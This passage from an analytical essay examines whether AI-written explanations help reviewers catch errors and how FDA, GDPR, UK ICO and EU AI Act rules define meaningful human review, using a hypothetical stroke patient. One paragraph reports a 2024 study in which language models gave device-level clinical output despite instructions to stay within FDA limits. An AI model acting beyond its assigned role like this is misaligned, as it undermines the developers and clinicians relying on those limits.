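Some studies find that explanations help. Spitzer and colleagues (2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) collected 2,020 assessments from 101 radiologists, who worked either without AI or with a language model's diagnosis in one of three formats. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI.

The comparison with no AI includes the benefit of receiving a diagnosis, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed. Comparing the formats with each other is also difficult, because the model's diagnoses were right 80% of the time when it reasoned step by step, but only 75% and 65% of the time in the other two formats.

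A radiologist who always copied the model's answer would therefore score 80% in the step-by-step format and 75% or 65% in the others. The step-by-step format could score highest even if nobody learned anything from the reasoning. The gap between 80% and 75% is only one case in twenty, so it may not account for the whole advantage. A cleaner experiment would have shown radiologists the same diagnoses with and without the reasoning, as the MIT Solve experiment did with its recommendations. The researchers could also compare the formats only on cases where the model's diagnosis was the same in all three.

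The study is still a reason not to assume that explanations always harm reviewers. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan, and a step she disagrees with may alert her to a wrong diagnosis. A diagnosis without reasoning gives her fewer specific claims to disagree with.

Other research on clinicians is mostly favourable too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, identified 34 studies that explicitly measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. It classified 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no impact and one as negative. But a positive effect on decisions need not mean better oversight. Xu and colleagues' lay participants became more accurate on average while getting worse at noticing mistakes. Only six studies in the review measured effects on safety, and two of them found positive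 effects and two found negative ones.

### Fluent prose and bare numbers

The harm explanations do to people's ability to catch errors is easily overstated. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) recounts the history of a paper by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two co-authors, originally called *The Persuasion Paradox*. People caught the AI's mistakes 16.2% of the time when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time when it gave only an estimate of how likely its answer was to be right.

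In August 2026 the researchers revised the paper and gave it a less dramatic title. The percentages were the same, but the researchers now reported that the differences between the four kinds of AI support were not statistically significant. If the kinds of support made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large in about 1 in 18 experiments (p = 0.055), and the usual threshold is 1 in 20.

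The result is weak evidence that explanations make errors harder to catch, and it doesn't show that they have no effect. It points in the same direction as the MIT Solve result and Xu and colleagues' results for lay people, so it seems reasonable to give it some weight. The researchers now conclude that no single kind of support works best everywhere. SmarterArticles suggests that much depends on whether the reader can check the explanation's claims.

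### Expertise

Expertise seems to explain part of the difference between these experiments, but the evidence is mixed. Lay people followed wrong explanations of skin images, while physicians and perhaps radiologists did better. In the MIT Solve experiment described in the 2024 draft, however, the AI's reasons influenced experts and non-experts alike.

"Expert" had a different meaning in that experiment, where it referred to people with a connection to MIT Solve. They presumably knew its competitions well but were not necessarily specialists in the technology or health problem behind each entry. Even a real specialist might struggle to say whether an unfamiliar project was promising enough. A doctor can compare an image with the established signs of disease she learned in training, so she has more grounds for disagreeing with the AI.

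This suggests that expertise protects a reviewer only against mistakes that her particular knowledge can expose. The physician in variant A could catch bad medical reasoning but not the missing day-seven note. Although a lay person reading about a mole can also look at it, the physician is in much the same position when judging what this man can manage.

Expertise may also be a disadvantage if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians gained less from written explanations than from predictions alone, although the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the explanations may have given physicians more to disagree with, including when the AI was right.

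### Workload

A busy reviewer has a strong incentive to rely on an explanation instead of reading the proposal herself. In a working-paper abstract on the MIT Solve experiment, Lane and Boussioux attribute the increased reliance on explained recommendations to the high cognitive load of rapid screening. *Innovating with Generative AI* describes how people under heavy load stop examining a proposal systematically and rely more on cues such as fluent writing, an expert source and an argument that seems coherent. Language models are good at producing fluent writing and arguments that seem coherent, whether or not the recommendation is right.

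A heavier workload could plausibly make explanations more harmful, but the main comparisons in these experiments don't test this because they varied only what the AI showed people. To establish the effect, researchers would need to give similar reviewers the same explained recommendations with different caseloads or time limits.

The number of decisions doesn't explain the difference between the experiments either. The MIT Solve screeners made about 13 decisions each on average, while Xu and colleagues' participants each judged 12 images and the radiologists each made 20 assessments. Reading a competition entry presumably takes longer than inspecting a photograph, so the screeners' workload may still have been heavier. But an insurer's physician who reviews refusals all day, each with a long file, would have much more reason to rely on the AI's written explanation than a volunteer making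 a dozen decisions.

### Whether the reader can check the claims

The effort of checking probably matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Examining the summary and explanation took people about as much effort as doing the reading task themselves, and they tended to accept the AI's answer without doing either. Helena Vasconcelos, a researcher on overreliance, argues that people engage more with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

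This could help explain why an explanation works in one setting and fails in another. If a refusal says that the patient has used all sixty of his covered days, the physician can count them in a minute. But checking whether the patient could manage rehabilitation may mean reading a week of therapists' notes. In that case, the explanation saves her no work unless she trusts it without checking, which is a strong temptation.

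The 2024 MIT Solve draft fits this account fairly well. The AI's reasons had no significant extra influence on screeners when the criteria were objective and could be compared with facts in the entry. They had more influence when the criteria were subjective and there was often no fact to look up. Being able to check a claim isn't always enough, however. In the case of the asymmetrical mole, lay people could see the feature that the explanation described but couldn't judge whether it supported the diagnosis.

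Human checks are most valuable when they add new information. A study of the online lender LendingClub, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found that human verification added information that the lender's algorithm lacked. Such verification is a different task from judging whether an AI's reasons sound right.

Reviewers in the MIT Solve experiment and Xu and colleagues' experiments could see the original entry or image, so in principle they could have caught the AI's errors, but many didn't. The physician in variant A, who can't see the record, would probably do worse.

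## The US medical software test: independently reviewing the basis

US law has a test for whether a medical professional can check a software recommendation for herself. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2016, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Software qualifies only if its developer intends it to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations.

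Developers can sell exempt software without the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examining it first. Congress has in effect let the professional's review replace the agency's, so it matters what counts as a review. Software that fails the test counts as a device. It can still be sold if its developer follows the rules for devices, which can include showing the FDA that the product is safe and effective.

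The test probably doesn't govern the insurer's software in the stroke case, because the same statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, separately exempts administrative software, including software for the "determination of health benefit eligibility". Lawyers could argue about whether that phrase covers medical necessity. But the hospital faces a similar decision about the same patient. Suppose its software reads his record and ranks the places he could go next: inpatient rehabilitation, a nursing facility or home with visiting therapists. A language model adds a paragraph of reasons. The software ranks the nursing facility first because it missed the day-seven note, and his hospital physician has to decide where he should go.

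### The four criteria

Software is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory-test devices, or patterns such as a continuous heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
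4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that "it is not the intent" that she rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The hospital's software arguably meets the first three, since it reads therapists' notes and gives a physician a ranked list of options. Whether it is exempt then depends on the fourth.

### What the FDA recommends

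The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it issued on January 6 and reissued with a small correction on January 29. The guidance isn't binding. For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers do four things in the software or its labelling:

- State the intended use, including which professionals and which patients the product is for.
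- Identify the inputs, with instructions on how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be.
- Describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. This covers the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies, so that the professional can judge whether it suits her own patients.
- Show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is known and unknown. Missing or corrupted data is one example.

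The FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient helps a professional, for example by showing how the patient's details match a guideline's criteria. It also wants recommendations to be based on inputs that "do not omit material information".

The day-seven note is certainly material, so the hospital's software falls short of that last recommendation in this case, but the physician may not be able to tell. Software can warn her about information it looked for and didn't find, such as a laboratory result. But if it looks for a therapist's note and finds the one from day three, it will report that nothing is missing.

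### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. It links this to automation bias, which it expects to be worse when people must act urgently and can't properly consider other information. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if its explanation is excellent.

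The boundary between time-critical decisions and others is vague. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours fails the test, but not all software that predicts harm within 24 hours does, as an FDA official explained at a public briefing in March (transcript in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). Use in acute care doesn't automatically make software a device either. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is time-critical. An article in the National Law Review points out that the term could cover many healthcare settings.

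This exclusion is the closest the guidance comes to addressing working conditions, but it covers only one reason for being short of time. A physician with forty discharge decisions before lunch may have three minutes for each, even though none is an emergency. In the FDA's examples of software that passes, the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training", and a developer can write that expectation into the product's labelling without knowing how busy any hospital is. In the experiments on explained recommendations, people also followed wrong advice when nobody's life depended on a quick answer.

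### Two nearly identical products

The FDA's examples show how it applies the fourth criterion. One product that passes recommends cancer drugs. It takes the diagnosis and demographics from the patient's medical record, searches a database of clinical studies, and gives the doctor a prioritised list of approved drugs. One product that fails does much the same for depression. (The FDA's full list of failing examples is also in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document.)

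| | Cancer drugs: passes | Depression treatments: fails |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Prioritised list | Prioritised list |
| Source of the ranking | Outcomes in clinical studies | Outcomes in clinical studies |
| Urgent decision | No | No |
| Patient information used | Identified | Identified |
| Full reports of the studies | Identified, with a summary of each study's strength | Not available to the user |
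| Studies that best match the patient | Identified | Not identified |
| Warnings from the drug labelling | Provided | Not provided |

A doctor using the cancer software can therefore find the study behind the top-ranked drug, see that most participants were twenty years younger than her patient, and choose another drug. A doctor using the depression software sees only the ranking and the patient information that went into it. She can still use her general knowledge to disagree, but she can't find out whether the ranking is based on one small trial or ten large ones.

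The FDA's distinction is sensible and resembles evidential independence. The cancer doctor can consult evidence that doesn't come from the software, because other people wrote the study reports. But the exemption doesn't depend on whether she reads them. If both doctors just prescribe the first drug on the list, the cancer software is still exempt and the depression software is still a device, although the doctors have behaved identically.

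Another example that fails the test uses a trained algorithm, instead of a database search, to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. According to the transcript from Innolitics, the FDA had three objections. The product doesn't adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record. It doesn't give enough detail about the development and validation data, such as patients' breast density and ethnicity, for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to her own patients. And it doesn't tell her which key variables influenced the recommendation. The FDA did not object to the use of a trained algorithm in itself.

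### What changed from 2022

The four criteria are in the statute, so the FDA couldn't change them. Its 2026 guidance differs from its 2022 guidance mainly in how it interprets the third. The FDA treats a specific output, such as one diagnosis or one treatment, as a directive and not a recommendation, so software that gives a single answer fails that criterion. In 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce the device rules against such software, a policy known as enforcement discretion, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the National Law Review, the FDA had proposed a broader version of this policy in an earlier draft and dropped it in 2022. The consultancy Hardian Health, in *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, describes the new policy as a relaxed reading of the third criterion.

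The policy puts more weight on the fourth criterion. A physician who sees a ranked list at least knows what the alternatives are. If the software shows her one option, she has to trust that no other was worth showing or work out the alternatives herself. In one of the FDA's examples, software sorts patients with chronic back pain into a single recommended pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgical specialist. Both pathways exist, so "only one option" must mean only one for this patient, and deciding that is a large part of the medical judgement the physician is supposed to review.

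The FDA also moved the exclusion of time-critical decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington thinks this leaves the agency's overall approach to urgent software unchanged. The move does matter for products with a single output, because software that fails only the third criterion can now benefit from enforcement discretion. Urgent software can't, because it fails the fourth.

FDA staff explained at the briefing that the recommendations on independent review stayed largely the same. The main addition is that developers should put the information that matters most for the decision first and make further detail available, so that users aren't overloaded. This is good advice for busy readers, but it depends on who or what selects the information that comes first. If the hospital's software selects it, the day-seven note will be at the bottom or left out.

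### Intent, information and behaviour

Under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to enable an independent review, and must not intend the professional to rely primarily on the recommendation. Because both requirements concern intent, on a literal reading a product could meet them even if every doctor who used it approved everything it recommended, as long as the developer intended them to review the recommendations independently.

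The FDA's wording is somewhat stricter. In its paraphrase, software should enable a review so that professionals "do not rely primarily on such recommendations, but rather on their own judgment". This omits the second reference to intent, so it sounds like a claim about how people behave. But the FDA doesn't routinely recommend measuring behaviour. In its guidance, it says only that some developers may need usability testing. When someone at the briefing asked what kind of testing would be adequate, the FDA official said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request test results if it doubted that a product met the criterion.

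In practice, a developer's main task is to supply the right information. This design makes sense because a developer controls what its software displays but not how carefully hospital staff read it, and it needs to know before launch whether its product is a device. If the test depended on how carefully staff read the information, the same software could be a device in one hospital and exempt in another.

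The drawback is that nobody has to check whether the information helps physicians catch wrong recommendations. An insurer or hospital can give a physician every item on the FDA's list and still have a reviewer who approves nearly all of the wrong recommendations. The test also doesn't require the physician to form a view before seeing the software's, or to have no stake in the decision. It covers evidential independence and, through the rule on urgent decisions, part of procedural independence.

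One provision of the statute depends less on intent. It lets the government bring exempt software back under regulation if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must consider, among other factors, whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the recommendation. This factor could cover workload, because a physician with three minutes for a long record arguably has no such opportunity. But using the provision requires a published finding, a proposed order and at least 30 days for public comment, so it can't serve as a routine check.

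### The case for allowing a language model to write the account

Neither the statute nor the FDA's guidance specifies who or what may write the account of the basis, so permissive and restrictive readings are both possible.

On the permissive reading, the professional must be able to review the basis, however the software produces the text that helps her do so. The FDA lets developers use alternative approaches if they enable independent review. It also recommends plain language for all software, however complex or proprietary, and language models are good at putting technical material into such language. In *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026), the Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, an industry group, similarly reads the FDA as judging statistical models, sets of rules and generative AI by the same standard, which includes whether a clinician can independently assess the basis of the output.

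The FDA's most direct statement on the subject also leans this way. The official at the FDA briefing said that software using a large language model "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently. That rules out a blanket ban, but it mostly restates the criterion and leaves open whether the model's own explanation can count towards meeting it.

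### The case against

The restrictive reading is based on another sentence in the guidance, where the FDA says a recommendation should rest on information whose meaning the intended user could be expected to understand *independently*. On this reading, if the hospital physician understands the basis only through a paragraph that the software wrote, she doesn't understand it independently.

That may read too much into one word. The FDA's examples for the sentence concern the underlying information. In them, the developer identifies the inputs, leaves out nothing material, and describes the quality of the data. A paragraph written by a language model could accompany this information without breaking the rule.

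The mammogram example gives the restrictive reading better support. The FDA faulted that product partly because the doctor couldn't learn which key variables had influenced its recommendation. A doctor can't learn that from a merely plausible explanation either, so a hospital physician who had only the paragraph of reasons could be just as badly informed.

In *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article on legal liability, Shiyi Xu goes further and argues that generative models fail the requirement in three ways. First, the real basis of a model's output is a calculation of probabilities for each successive word or part of a word, and nobody can present that calculation as reasoning a clinician could inspect. The explanation is just more output from the same model. Second, a citation may be invented or may not support the claim, and the clinician can't know without checking every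 source. Third, a single confident answer hides how uncertain the model was. Xu thinks such an answer can comply with the letter of the guidance while defeating its purpose.

The first argument seems too strong. If the basis had to be the calculation itself, few complex trained algorithms could pass. But the FDA's objections to the mammogram software all concerned missing information that its developer could have supplied. In the FDA's examples, the basis consists of inputs, guidelines, studies and the reasons for a ranking. A developer might be able to identify the key variables by rerunning the model with changed inputs.

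The second argument is more persuasive, and Xu illustrates the problem with an invented case. An 82-year-old man who weighs 58 kg needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, but doctors should halve it for patients who meet at least two of three conditions: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, and blood creatinine of at least 1.5 mg/dL, a sign of weak kidneys. His creatinine is 1.7, so he meets all three. The model reads his details correctly but recommends the full dose, citing made-up guideline text under which he doesn't qualify for the lower one. A hurried physician approves it, and the patient has a severe bleed.

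The case also shows what the FDA's recommendations could achieve. If the software had displayed the three thresholds from the drug's official labelling beside the patient's three numbers, the physician could have seen the mistake in seconds. The thresholds would have to come from the labelling itself, not from a model-generated summary of it. The FDA similarly recommends that software that warns about drug interactions link directly to a trusted, current source.

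This suggests a reading between the two, in which a language model may write a guide to the basis but the guide can't replace it. The FDA's examples pass because of materials such as study reports, practice guidelines and dated measurements, all of which a professional could use without an AI-written paragraph. Under this reading, hospital software that offered only the paragraph would fail, but it could pass if it also gave the inputs, the sources and the validation results. The FDA has not explicitly adopted this reading, but it fits the examples better than either of the others.

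Even software that passed the test on this reading could mislead the hospital physician about the day-seven note. But she can walk down the corridor and ask the patient or his therapist, which the insurer's physician in variant A cannot do. The FDA relies on something like this safeguard when it describes a professional combining the software's recommendations with other information she already has. A legislature that copied the phrase "independently review the basis" into an insurance law would need to make sure the reviewer also had other information.

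### Problems in practice

A developer who accepts the middle reading may still struggle to supply what the FDA recommends. In *FDA loosens the reins*, the law firm McDermott advises companies whose products rely on large language models to consider whether the training data is accessible enough for a professional to complete her review. A hospital software company that builds on another firm's model may know little about that data. Even with a full description, a physician could hardly judge whether an enormous collection of text represented her stroke patients. Test results for the finished product on similar patients would probably be more useful to her.

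Language models also don't always stay within the role that a developer gives them. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter's *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024) tested two popular models on clinical scenarios. Both readily gave output that would make them devices, despite instructions to follow the FDA's rules. This happened most often in simulated emergencies, according to Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*. Those models are now old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. But the finding shows a weakness in a test based on intended use, since a developer can sincerely label a product as unsuitable for urgent decisions and the model may still answer an urgent question.

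As of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA had published a discussion paper on such devices the month before, but it doesn't help developers decide whether their products are devices, as Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's paper is not even draft guidance, so formal policy could be years away.

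Under one idea in the paper, companies could voluntarily file information about their general-purpose models with the FDA, and device makers could then cite it in their own applications. This might solve the problem of undisclosed training data for the regulator, but it wouldn't help a physician using exempt software, because the information would go to the FDA and not to her.

When developers test a device, the FDA expects the adjudicators who decide the right answer for each test case to be independent. The discussion paper extends that expectation to language models used as adjudicators, according to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026). No equivalent rule covers a language model that explains a recommendation to the physician who has to review it.

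The FDA received hundreds of comments on the paper (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Some groups representing healthcare providers wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their comments concern regulated devices, but the argument also poses a problem for the exemption, which leaves the evaluation of a product largely to the professional who uses it. If the providers are right, a physician can't do much with a description of an algorithm's training and validation. She is much better placed to judge whether the recommendation suits her patient, and for that she needs the facts of the patient's case.

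## Meaningful involvement and effective oversight in data protection and AI law

The FDA's test concerns what a product lets a professional review, so a product can pass even if no doctor reviews anything. European data protection law concerns what a human reviewer did before a decision about someone took effect. If the reviewer did too little, the decision counts as automated, even if the reviewer signed it.

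If the stroke patient's insurer were in Europe, it would have a strong reason to maintain that its physician's review was real. An automated refusal would use his health data, and EU law permits automated decisions based on such data only in narrow circumstances.

### Article 22 and the regulators' guidelines

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) quotes the article in full in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A company may still automate a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on health data, the company also needs suitable safeguards and either explicit consent or a substantial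 public interest.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "approve" on every case. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it with guidelines that their joint board, the EDPB, endorsed in 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

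The requirement to consider all the relevant data comes closest of these to evidential independence, but it concerns how complete the reviewer's information is, not where it comes from. An insurer could argue that the physician in variant A considered the data by reading the AI's paragraph about it, but that argument fails because the paragraph leaves out the day-seven note. If the paragraph had left out nothing important, the guidelines' wording would give her no clear reason to look further, even though she couldn't have known that it was complete.

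The GDPR does more to help the affected person understand an automated decision than to help the reviewer understand it. Companies that make automated decisions under Article 22 must give the people affected "meaningful information about the logic involved". No equivalent provision entitles the reviewer to such information or sets a standard for any she receives.

The patient may lose his right to this information if the physician's review counts as meaningful, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Scholars disagree about whether the right also covers decisions outside Article 22 (Metikoš, 2023). If it doesn't, a company that successfully defends its human review as meaningful also doesn't have to explain its system.

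### When a score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what information it held on her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also pointed out that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

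The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The court saw a risk that companies would otherwise get around Article 22 by separating the scoring from the decision.

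The ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores depends on how much the lender actually relies on the score, not on whether the lender can ignore it. Adding a well-written explanation to every score would probably not have changed the outcome, because lenders who still refused nearly everyone with a bad score would have drawn on the scores just as strongly.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to variant A. The court was worried about a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another makes the decision, but an insurer that runs its own AI system is responsible for both steps. The more direct question for that insurer is whether its own decision was solely automated. SCHUFA would matter more if an outside company ran the system and sent the insurer its recommendations.

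It is also hard to tell how strongly someone draws on a recommendation. Frequent agreement with an AI is only weak evidence of reliance on it. Suppose an AI is right in 98% of yes-or-no cases, and a physician who never sees its output is also right in 98%. If their errors are independent, they will agree about 96% of the time, even though the AI has no influence on her. The lenders' near-automatic refusals were better evidence, because the lenders saw the score first and didn't know what it was based on.

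The EDPS, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests that an organisation should presume a system is making the decisions when operators rely heavily on its recommendations, and apply effective oversight accordingly. This is advice about good practice, since the EDPS paper disclaims any legal interpretation. But the presumption would sensibly shift the burden to the organisation, which is much better placed than a patient to find out how its reviewers behave.

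### Two reviewers and one interview

Dutch courts examined a human review in detail after Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts. Uber used software to detect possible fraud. Members of a specialised team investigated each alert, using internal protocols and their own experience, and could deactivate an account only if two of them agreed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

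The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on April 4, 2023. It held that the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023, where a barrister had advised the drivers' lawyer). TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge its employees had. Uber replied that its processes were robust and included meaningful human review.

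According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found real human intervention plausible for one of the four drivers because an Uber employee had interviewed him before the company deactivated his account. It saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the other three or let them give their side. It also found that Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the decisions.

Uber's written procedure required two reviewers to agree and told them to consider facts beyond the software's output. The court wanted evidence that the reviewers had followed it in these drivers' cases. An insurer in the same position would have to show what its physician knew and did about the patient in question, so a policy telling all physicians to review carefully would not be enough.

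The interview also gave the reviewer a source of information the software didn't have. A call to the stroke patient's therapist would do the same for the physician, and would probably reveal the progress the patient had made by day seven. The court treated the interview as evidence that a human had been involved, but it did not make outside information a general requirement. Uber might have won all four cases if it had kept better records of what its employees did.

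In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over account deactivations between 2018 and 2022, but the case is less useful for showing what counts as a good review. The authority found a complete absence of human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that received the drivers' complaint. Uber disputes this and has appealed, so there is no final court decision, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

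### The UK's new wording

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has now rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect on February 5, 2026, as Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, notes:

- Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".
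- Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, including health data.
- Article 22C gives people safeguards, such as the right to contest the decision and to have a human intervene.
- Article 22D lets a government minister specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge. Companies can therefore automate more decisions. But because of the restrictions on sensitive data, it would still matter to the insurer whether its physician's review was meaningful.

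Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. This matters, according to the ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (March 2026), because profiling is often so complex that reviewers struggle to explain or challenge the result. A prediction that a patient couldn't keep up with therapy would seem to be profiling, so the physician's limited understanding of it should count against the insurer.

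The draft lists five things a human should do or have. She should:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- consider the relevant information "on which the decision was based".

The reviewer has to meet these criteria for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. The organisation should also keep a record of the reviewer's involvement. The ICO's consultation closed on May 29 (ICO, 2026), and the guidance still appears to be a draft. Regulations that came into force on May 12 also require the ICO to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice*, 2026).

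The wording of the fifth criterion could cause trouble. The EU guidelines refer to all the relevant data, but the UK draft refers to the data on which the decision was based. The AI based its recommendation on the day-three note. If the physician in variant B opens the link and reads that note, she has arguably met the UK version of the criterion, even if she doesn't consider the day-seven note, which is highly relevant but wasn't a basis for the recommendation.

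The ICO may not have intended this. "The decision" could mean the physician's final decision rather than the AI's recommendation, and the five criteria aren't meant to be exhaustive. But one of the draft's examples supports the narrower reading. In it, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement without mentioning whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation.

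### Information the AI did not consider

The ICO used to ask more of reviewers. In 2019, two of its staff, Binns and Gallo, wrote in *Automated Decision Making* that a reviewer must consider all the available input data and "other additional factors". They warned that automation bias and outputs that people can't interpret could turn a system meant to support decisions into one that makes them.

To address the first risk, the ICO recommended that reviewers have information the AI hasn't considered. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, gives the ICO's example of an employer whose AI scores job applications on measurable properties, such as years of experience. The reviewer might interview the candidate and consider the interview alongside the score.

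The ICO's later guidance, *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, says that if reviewers can use only the same data as the AI, they are "arguably" not taking additional factors into account, so the decision may count as solely automated. The ICO wrote this for the old Article 22, and the new draft's five criteria don't repeat it.

This position is closer to evidential independence than any other official test here, but not quite the same. In variant C, the physician reads the patient's whole record before she sees the AI's recommendation. If the AI had the same record, she has no additional data, and under a strict reading of the guidance, this would count against her. Yet her own reading of the shared record is valuable, because she can catch the AI's mistake by reading a note it overlooked.

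To be useful to the reviewer, new information also has to bear on the mistakes the AI might make. An insurer could give the physician in variant A the patient's postcode and marital status, which the AI never used, but these wouldn't help her decide whether he could manage several hours of therapy.

The ICO suggests assessing interpretability by asking whether the reviewer can predict how the output would change with different inputs, identify the most important inputs, and recognise when the output might be wrong. If she can't interpret the output and has no reliable explanation tool, she may begin to agree with it without real judgement, which would make her decisions "effectively" solely automated.

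The ICO warns that LIME, which fits a simple model around a single output, does not represent the system's actual logic and can mislead people. It tells organisations to assess whether such a tool would help their reviewers. So a company can't just add an explanation that reviewers find easy to read, because the explanation must also be reliable.

The ICO was in effect distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones. It had statistical tools like LIME in mind, but its warning applies at least as well to a paragraph from a language model. The physician in variant A would struggle to answer any of the ICO's three questions. She could guess from the paragraph that stamina was the most important input, but she could not check this.

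### What the ICO found in recruitment

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a 2026 report on recruitment, found that most of the employers the ICO contacted believed their tools only supported decisions. These employers required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores and choose who went through to the next stage, but the evidence indicated that the employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

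In one case study, a tool rated candidates red, amber or green. The manager could open every candidate's answers and had been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrated on the green candidates, looked at some of the amber ones, and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that she had rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections and that these rejections were therefore solely automated decisions.

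The ICO judged the decisions by what the manager did. Under the FDA's approach to medical software, her access to the answers would have counted in the product's favour whether or not she read them. The physician in variant B would be in a similar position to the manager if she never opened the links.

The case study also shows why average review times can be misleading. The same manager, using the same tool on the same day, made meaningful decisions about some candidates and automated ones about others. An insurer might find that its physicians average eight minutes per file, but they could be spending fifteen minutes on each approval that costs the company money and one minute on each refusal. The law applies to each decision separately, so the time spent on approvals doesn't help a patient whose refusal got only a minute of review.

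This may be common. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals that the ICO cites, 37% reported automating rejections entirely. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The ICO contrasts the case study with a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, has access to other material such as CVs, and then decides. It regards her involvement as meaningful. The mention of CVs suggests that the ICO hasn't entirely dropped its older view about additional information, even though the draft's criteria don't include it.

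Under the ICO's earlier guidance, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. For monitoring, this combined test is better than looking at the agreement rate alone.

### Oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system as well as the decision. Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and requires their providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

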